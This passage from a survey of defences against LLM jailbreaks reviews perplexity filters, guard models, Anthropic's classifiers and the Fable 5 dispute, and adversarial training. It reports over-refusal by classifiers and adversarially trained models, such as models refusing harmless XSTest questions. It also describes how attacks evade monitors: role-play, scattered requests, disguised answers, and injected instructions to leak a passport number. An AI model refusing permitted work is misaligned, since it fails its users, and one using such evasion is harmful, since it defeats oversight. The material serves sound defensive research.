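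Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn attacks. Of the other two, Phi-4 gave harmful help on 24 and Granite 4.1 on 56. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Self-denoised smoothing, the one method not described above, hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over several reconstructions.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
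|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |

The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks, even with ten-token windows. The records came from running 100 prompts with six models and five thresholds, so there were far fewer distinct attacks than records. The attacks were at least as predictable as ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most legitimate traffic.

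Erase-and-check gave the same average whether the auditors deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. A role-play jailbreak has no separate suffix to remove, and cutting its ending leaves most of the story in place. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover these prompts. Semantic smoothing has a similar problem because a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a role-play scenario also preserves the attack.

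Under SmoothLLM, attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the scenario readable but make the text less like the harmful requests Phi-4 learned to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the result needs replication. The increase is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but the auditors made 30 such comparisons and did not correct for the number. Attack success on DeepSeek-R1 also rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, which can't have caused the increase because it can only block prompts. Some of the differences must therefore come from variation between runs or from how the auditors set up the tests. Under self-denoised smoothing, attack success fell sharply on Granite but rose on Phi-4.

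The sixth defence was a monitor for multi-turn attacks, which the auditors tested on 6,000 conversations of four turns each. It scores each turn for signs of harm and keeps a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

The score ℓᵢ is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than like harmless conversation, and negative otherwise. The monitor stops the conversation when the total G reaches a threshold. In theory, this rule detects an attack as quickly as possible for a given false-alarm rate, provided that scores tend to be positive once the attack begins.

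Attackers obtained harmful help in 2,526 of these conversations, and the monitor missed 2,220 of them. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations. The paper counts the latter as false alarms, although that group would also include any failed attacks. Each turn was polite and looked harmless, so the monitor's running total kept returning to zero. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn attack even without a defence, gave harmful help in 75.7% of these conversations.

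This result is stronger evidence about the version in the audit than about the original monitor. The published method did not specify how to add up evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose their own rule. The original had stopped 93% of attacks on its own benchmark, where the individual steps looked more suspicious. The monitor also judges content, so its failure is as relevant to behavioural moderation as to anomaly detection.

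### Is a cheap filter still worth running?

Google's tests on Gemini show the same divide between gibberish and fluent text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, hid instructions in an email telling the model to send the user's passport number to an attacker. This is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, but the filter works the same way, by scoring the text the attacker controls. They set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. The filter then caught 75% of random-token attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that write fluent instructions.

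Shi and colleagues reported that, on Gemini 2.0 with the perplexity filter in place, the best fluent string succeeded in 99.8% of test cases and the best random-token string in 97.8%, even though the search had not taken the filter into account. Catching most gibberish strings does little to stop an attacker who can try several and reuse one that gets through.

The main argument for keeping such a filter is that it removes one class of attack with very little extra computation. If the protected model does the scoring, it already computes the necessary probabilities. Perplexity also remains a strong signal for some kinds of gibberish. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), perplexity scores from a one-billion-parameter model almost perfectly separated real user queries from 128 strings that a GCG-based search had produced for identifying a model's owner. Filters have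 also changed what attackers do. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes low perplexity as a constraint that new jailbreak methods now have to meet in practice.

A perplexity filter adds more protection when gibberish prompts would otherwise work against the model. In Luo and Han's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, GCG prompts succeeded less often than plain harmful requests. A filter in front of that model would mostly block attacks that already fail, and it would still raise false alarms for users who write code or rare languages. The filter helps more on an older open-weight model, because GCG works well against it. But attackers can instead copy a role-play prompt from a public forum, as the auditors did, and the filter is unlikely to flag it.

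## Behavioural moderation: judging requests and answers against a policy

Behavioural moderation can catch a role-play prompt that a perplexity filter would let through, because it checks for the forbidden content itself. The usual tool is a guard model, which applies a written policy to live traffic.

### Building a guard model

Developers of a guard model start with the policy. They collect or generate examples, label them under the policy, fine-tune a language model to predict the labels, and choose a score above which the service will block a request or answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes these steps for a system Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

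Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. Its sample rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or producing them on a larger scale. Other rules list permitted subjects, such as common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues considered the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained on chemistry only through forbidden examples could learn to react to the vocabulary alone.

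Anthropic then used a "helpful-only" language model, which has had no training to refuse, to write the training examples. These were questions in every category of the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals. The developers created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and placing them inside known jailbreaks. An automated attacker added new single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and outside contractors supplied more harmless text.

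The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The input classifier receives the whole prompt inside a template that explains the task, and predicts the label as if it were the next word. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

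L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over every token t in the answer

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including it limits how much fine-tuning changes the underlying language model.

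A service can't take back a decision to stop an answer, so Sharma and colleagues also tried training on the highest estimate so far instead of the current one, which improved performance. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6. The service stops at the second token, so the third estimate makes no difference. If the answer is harmless, training on the running maximum (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) penalises the classifier for a false alarm that the later drop to 0.4 would otherwise partly hide.

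### What different guards read and report

Published guards differ in what they take as input and how much they report. Besides Meta's two guards, the table covers WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. Academic researchers developed GuardReasoner, also from 2025.

| Guard | What it reads | What it outputs | Where its policy comes from |
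|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A prompt, alone or with its answer | Safe or unsafe, and which hazard categories apply | A list of categories in its instructions, on which it also trained |
| Prompt Guard | A prompt or other incoming text | Whether the text looks like an attack | Examples of attacks, with no policy on harmful subjects |
| WildGuard | A prompt, alone or with its answer | Whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful | Its training examples |
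| GuardReasoner | A prompt, alone or with its answer | Written reasoning, then the same three judgements as WildGuard | Its training examples |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The operator's own policy and the text to check | Written reasoning, then a decision under that policy | The operator, who supplies it with each check |

A guard with several outputs gives the operator choices that Prompt Guard does not. If WildGuard reports a harmful prompt and a refusal, there is no harmful answer to block, but the operator may still want to record the attempt. With Llama Guard's categories, an operator can block help with weapons and only log another kind of violation.

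An operator who wants to forbid a new subject can rewrite the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and use it immediately, whereas WildGuard would need new examples and more training. But a guard that writes out its reasoning for every check is slower and costs more to run. Anthropic tried classifiers that relied on instructions alone before settling on fine-tuned models. Sharma and colleagues preferred these because developers can correct their weaknesses systematically and because a specialised model can need much less computation. Changing the constitution then requires generating new data and retraining the classifier.

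### Checking the prompt, the answer or both

A guard that checks only the prompt must classify it without the protected model's answer. It may block an alarming question that the model would have answered safely, or pass an innocent-looking one that leads to a harmful answer.

A guard that checks only the answer can judge the help itself, but an answer may mean little without its question. "Mix the two and leave them overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous, and "yes, the second one" can't be judged on its own. Checking the question and answer together solves this problem, but the guard then has more text to process, and a large guard has to keep running for as long as the model is writing.

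These difficulties remain even when the policy is very simple. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, a 2024 study, tested defences under a policy that forbade only helping a user make a bomb. Some attacks got past each of the standard defences, which were safety training, adversarial training and separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. A new classifier that read the request and the answer as one transcript outperformed them but still failed in some circumstances. People rarely disagree about whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, so a vague policy probably wasn't the main cause of these failures.

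The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers covered a wider domain and were trained on many more disguises. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A grading model compared each answer with a list of details that a full answer should contain. No attacker got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and none got more than six answers with a similar level of detail to that model's.

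A bug in the surrounding software made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. Up to 128 more tokens could reach the user after the output classifier raised its flag, so the attack would have succeeded even though the classifier worked.

That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic therefore trained a second version, with a new constitution on chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. The system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on the company's ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though some of those extra refusals may have been correct, so this isn't quite a false positive rate. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed for answering. Human attackers did not test the second version in the same way as the prototype, so the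 3,000 hours of human attacks are not direct evidence of how well it resists them.

### From two classifiers to one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, so the request never reached the input classifier in one piece. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

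Disguises like these make the model less useful to the attacker, because it also has to decode and encode text. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The average drop reassured Anthropic's researchers, but the gap between the two attacks worried them more, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

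The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable at this stage because the model has to reassemble it before replying. They didn't need a new training method, as they found that their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

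They then asked human attackers to find universal jailbreaks for both designs, using eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. To keep the comparison fair, they set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

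| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The older design also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The researchers thought this made little difference because a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifier. The stronger argument for the exchange classifier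 is that it has information the older design lacked, and the earlier attacks exploited that lack.

It also took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, because a larger model checked the answers. Anthropic later reduced this by first running checks that need less compute, including a probe on the protected model's activations.

### Legitimate for one user, harmful from another

Reading the whole exchange doesn't help if the harm depends on who is asking. A company may hire a specialist to break into its own servers, and the specialist's questions can match a criminal's word for word. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5:

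- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, which offer much more to attackers than to defenders
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and turning a software flaw into a working attack
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find
- benign uses, such as debugging, installing security updates and studying past vulnerabilities

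Anthropic intended the classifiers to block the first two groups, and its safety margin also covers much of the third. It wrote that legitimate and harmful requests in the second group differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A classifier has no direct information about either, and criminals can also claim to have permission. Anthropic chose to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

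When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers. Everyone else got Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

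Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure is not comparable with the 0.38% from 2025, because one session can contain many requests and a fallback still produces an answer. The new boundary was still clearly strict. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. Bai's *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (2026) reported that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that the model would not even read a blog post about anything touching on cybersecurity.

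In early tests, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and an outside partner obtained no harmful help with single cyberattack requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) described this as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

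The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get restricted cybersecurity help from Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and without payment. She told The Atlantic that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and that some further manual steps followed (quoted in Willison, 2026). She thought the model was doing what a defender would want.

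The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused. Nolan also reports that an official said other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

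Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. Other public models could find them without any bypass. The company warned that recalling models for such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, reported that the technique had revealed several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

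Those tests are good evidence that the incident gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what the same phrasing might have produced from harder code, which was closer to the government's concern. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Moussouris's opinion is more independent, though it concerns the same report.

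Requests to fix insecure code are difficult for any content-based policy, because fixing a vulnerability requires finding it first. Anthropic's categories treat debugging as benign and advanced vulnerability finding as high-risk. A classifier can try to tell the two apart by how hard the flaw is to find, but that may become clear only once the model has found it.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier on the reported behaviour. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

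The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated the risks the models "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. These commitments included working with the government on security protocols and reporting malicious activity.

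The agreement left open how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) had listed a model that nobody could jailbreak as one way out of the conflict, but noted that this might be impossible. Anthropic instead proposed a five-level severity scale. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find. The first criterion depends on what else is available to attackers at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been a serious incident before the flaw became public, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

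Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the work on the scale. Techzine pointed out that OpenAI was not among them, but in September OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Moving the boundary

A provider can greatly narrow what a classifier blocks by revising its policy, as Anthropic did for biology. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked nearly all biology questions. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the benefit should go to people with everyday health questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Anthropic checked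 that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous requests but did not report what proportion it missed.

Requests for professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic uses two examples to explain why better wording can't settle these cases. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company plans to rely on checking who these scientists are and to loosen safeguards for those it approves.

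OpenAI also uses information about the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra, including trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later review of suspicious activity. OpenAI sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged. At first, only a limited group of testers can use the model for the most advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

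Account checks give a service grounds to treat two identical requests differently based on who sent them, which a classifier that sees only the text cannot do. But an honest researcher with a new account may look risky, and an attacker can steal or buy an account with a good record.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, and commits the company to preparing those safeguards in advance. Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause would last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard.

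## Adversarial training: teaching the model to refuse attacked requests

Adversarial training builds protection into the model itself, so the protection does not depend on the operator keeping a guard model running. Developers attack the model during training and adjust its weights so that it refuses the attacked requests.

### The two steps

Each round of training has an inner step and an outer step. The inner step takes a harmful request x and searches a set of allowed changes for the change δ that makes a harmful answer ŷ most likely:

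δ* = the allowed δ with the highest log p(ŷ | x + δ)

The outer step then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = − log p(y | x + δ*) + log p(ŷ | x + δ*) − log p(y′ | x′)

averaged over many examples. Here y is a refusal, while x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse the attacked request, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third term preserves ordinary usefulness. Without it, training can produce a model that refuses everything.

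Researchers call this a min-max problem because the inner step looks for the attack that maximises the loss, and the outer step minimises the loss on that attack. Suppose the inner step finds a suffix that gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6. The outer step changes the weights until the same suffix gives that answer a probability of 0.1. The next inner step must then find a different weakness in the updated model.

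The search for attacks has to continue as the model changes during training. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with every attack prepared in advance against the original model. At least one of their test attacks then succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, compared with 25% when they generated new attacks throughout training.

### Where the inner step acts

Searching for attacks in text is slow because an attacker can only replace a token, not change it slightly. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which avoids starting each search from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 attacked requests. In each round, it picks eight, improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG and updates the model. Every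 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even so, 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for attacks by changing the numbers in token embeddings instead of the tokens themselves. These numbers can change by any small amount, so a gradient shows directly which change would help the attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues limited the size of each change and took ten gradient steps per attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so it wasn't obvious that the training would help against real prompts.

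Xhonneux and colleagues found that training against embedding attacks also protects against text attacks. Among versions of Gemma, a small open-weight model, resistance to embedding attacks correlated closely with resistance to GCG (r = 0.99). When they repeated the fine-tuning without attacks, robustness did not improve. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why the protection transfers to text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theoretical result that training against suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the training length would roughly quadruple the length covered. That would save a lot of computation, but the result does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole request.

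Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes small changes to activations deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed activations at four layers, and only at the prompt's token positions. Models represent more abstract features in these layers than in the input, so the researchers hoped that training there would reach the mechanisms behind harmful answers. Like circuit breakers, LAT works through activations, but unlike them it searches for attacks.

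MixAT rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for the most damaging change to the rewritten text's embeddings. By default, half of the training batches use plain requests instead of rewritten ones. One variant also includes some GCG suffixes.

Dékány and colleagues estimated what each method costs for Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The H200 in the table is a newer GPU than the A100.

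| Method | What the inner step changes | Training time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix | 16 hours on eight A100s | $192 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s | $20 |
| LAT | Activations | 1 hour 40 minutes on one H200 | $8 |
| MixAT | Wording, then embeddings | 4 hours on two A100s | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | Wording or suffix, then embeddings | 16 hours on one H200 | $80 |

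The estimated saving depends on what researchers measure. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation as their approach, measured in passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that R2D2 needed more than 700 times as much as theirs by a similar measure, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. In dollars, the cheaper methods in the table cost between a twentieth and a tenth as much as R2D2.

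These are small sums for a large developer, although *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes attacks on tokens as costly to generate. Testing the retrained model can be more expensive. Dékány and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests in their main tests because running every attack on more would have required too much computation.

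### R2D2 against attacks it had not trained on

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model trained against GCG would also resist other attacks. They applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr, which has the same base model but was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the share of attack prompts that produced the harmful behaviour, across 400 text requests. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model judged the answers to most requests and counted a clear attempt at the task as a success even if it contained mistakes.

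| Attack | How it produces prompts | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a gibberish suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Uses an older form of token search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Reuses handwritten templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Searches for readable prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Rewrites the request persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Has a language model write prompts from examples | 62.0% | 43.5% |
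| PAIR | Has a language model revise the prompt after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Has a language model explore several lines of revision | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 stopped most attacks based on token search but had little effect on PAIR and TAP. The contrast was even greater on the 200 requests that needed no supporting text or copyrighted material, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers might need to train against several kinds of attack, rather than just one.

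Fluency alone doesn't explain these results, because handwritten jailbreaks are also fluent and R2D2 cut their success rate by about four fifths. PAIR and TAP can also react to a refusal, but this advantage is only part of the explanation. When Mazeika and colleagues tried TAP prompts written for a different model, the prompts still succeeded 54.3% of the time.

Without any attack, the R2D2 model complied with 48% of the harmful requests that came with a supporting passage of text, compared with 1% of the 200 self-contained ones. The comparison with Zephyr overstates what training on attacks contributed, because R2D2 also taught its model to refuse harmful requests in general, which Zephyr had never learned to do.

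### How much the attacks add to ordinary refusal training

Ordinary refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and doesn't search for attacks. A developer can also train a model to recall the relevant rules in its safety policy and reason about whether a request breaks them before it answers. This doesn't require a search either, but the model has to generate extra text for its reasoning with every request. Both kinds of training can include known jailbreaks among their examples, but adversarial training in the strict sense also searches for new attacks on the model as it learns.

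Sheshadri and colleagues measured what the search added for Llama 3 8B. They first gave the model more refusal training, then repeated the training with attacks on its embeddings and activations. "Prefilling" in the table means the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| More refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
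| Refusal training with attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone. Against PAIR, refusal training without attacks made the model slightly more vulnerable, and only the version with attacks helped. The true attack success rates may be lower than reported, because the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge marked as harmful were not harmful. The experiment also can't show whether the attacks on embeddings or those on activations produced the gain.

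A model can learn to refuse without learning to recognise harm. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions that began with the same words, but answered both when they began with "Could you please". The harmful requests used in training had mostly been commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

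The knowledge tests commonly used to measure usefulness can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat template, the markers that signal a conversation with a user. R2D2 did well on these tests but refused many simple requests in a chat. Dékány and colleagues later gave it 40 harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, and it answered 30% of them, while a CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5%.

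### Preparing for attacks that do not exist yet

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to protect models against attacks they never saw in training. Dékány and colleagues tested MixAT in seven ways: with plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks, PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG. PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive, is the only one of these attacks that the standard version of MixAT uses in training. The researchers counted the defence as failing on a request if any of the seven tests got harmful help from the model. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

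| Model | Broken, no defence | Broken, CAT | Broken, MixAT | XSTest answered, no defence | XSTest answered, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

MixAT protected the models much better than CAT did, but three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The CAT versions of those three models answered only 42% to 52% of these requests. An ordinary chatbot can't refuse this many harmless questions because they sound alarming, so the low attack success rates overstate how useful these versions would be.

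The results for single attacks are less reliable than the combined figures. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against the CAT version of Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the CAT model released by Xhonneux and colleagues. Both groups used 40 requests from HarmBench, but the differences are too large to come only from the small sample. This suggests that details of how the groups ran the attacks or judged the answers strongly affected the success rates.

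*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) treats new attacks largely as recombinations of techniques from earlier jailbreaks, and trains the model on the techniques that recur. If this view is right, developers could prepare for many future attacks by training on a limited set of techniques. The approach would help less against a technique with no precedent.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, the attacker, to rewrite harmful requests. They gave it no jailbreak templates, so it had to find techniques itself. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for how specific and convincing the target's answer was and one for how well the answer served the original request. If the attacker turned a request for weapon-making instructions into a question about the history of weapons, the target might answer fully, but the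 second score would be close to zero, and so would the reward.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the attacker's successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning alone raised the refusal rate on these from 0% to 48%. They sampled many answers from the partly trained model and used its best refusals, together with ordinary requests and helpful answers, for a further stage of training.

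They tested the trained model on five kinds of attack that were not used in its training. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing its harmful content is, with 0 for a refusal. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. When they repeated the training with PAIR prompts in place of the attacker's rewrites, the reduction was only 28.6%. The method and the base model were the same, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the choice of training attacks affects how well protection generalises.

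The protection varied by attack. The average score for AutoDAN on one set of requests fell from 0.509 to 0.128, while PAIR's fell only from 0.705 to 0.565. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu became slightly more effective on one of the two test sets. After three rounds of attack and defence, the average score across all attacks had fallen by 76%.

The first round already had serious side effects. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests drawn from the same dataset as the harmless requests in its training, but it answered only 44.4% of those in XSTest. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures and 8% of those about harmless events in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues present this as a reasonable trade-off because so many jailbreaks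 use fiction, though a company that sells a writing assistant would probably disagree.

*Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations that a jailbreak might produce, without using known attack strategies, and trains a defence to push those activations towards a refusal. Because the defence changes activations while the model is running, it also belongs to the representation analysis family.

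### Google's training of Gemini

Google adversarially fine-tuned Gemini 2.5, a large commercial model, to resist indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The aim was for it to ignore injected instructions and continue with the user's task. Shi and colleagues created varied conversations in which Gemini used tools, then inserted thousands of injections that had worked. To produce examples of good behaviour, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers that carried out only the user's request. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

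They then ran new attacks designed against Gemini 2.5 and compared them with attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0. The goal of each attack was to make the model send out a passport number by email or through a calendar event. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
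| Beam search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-critic (fluent text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP (fluent text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

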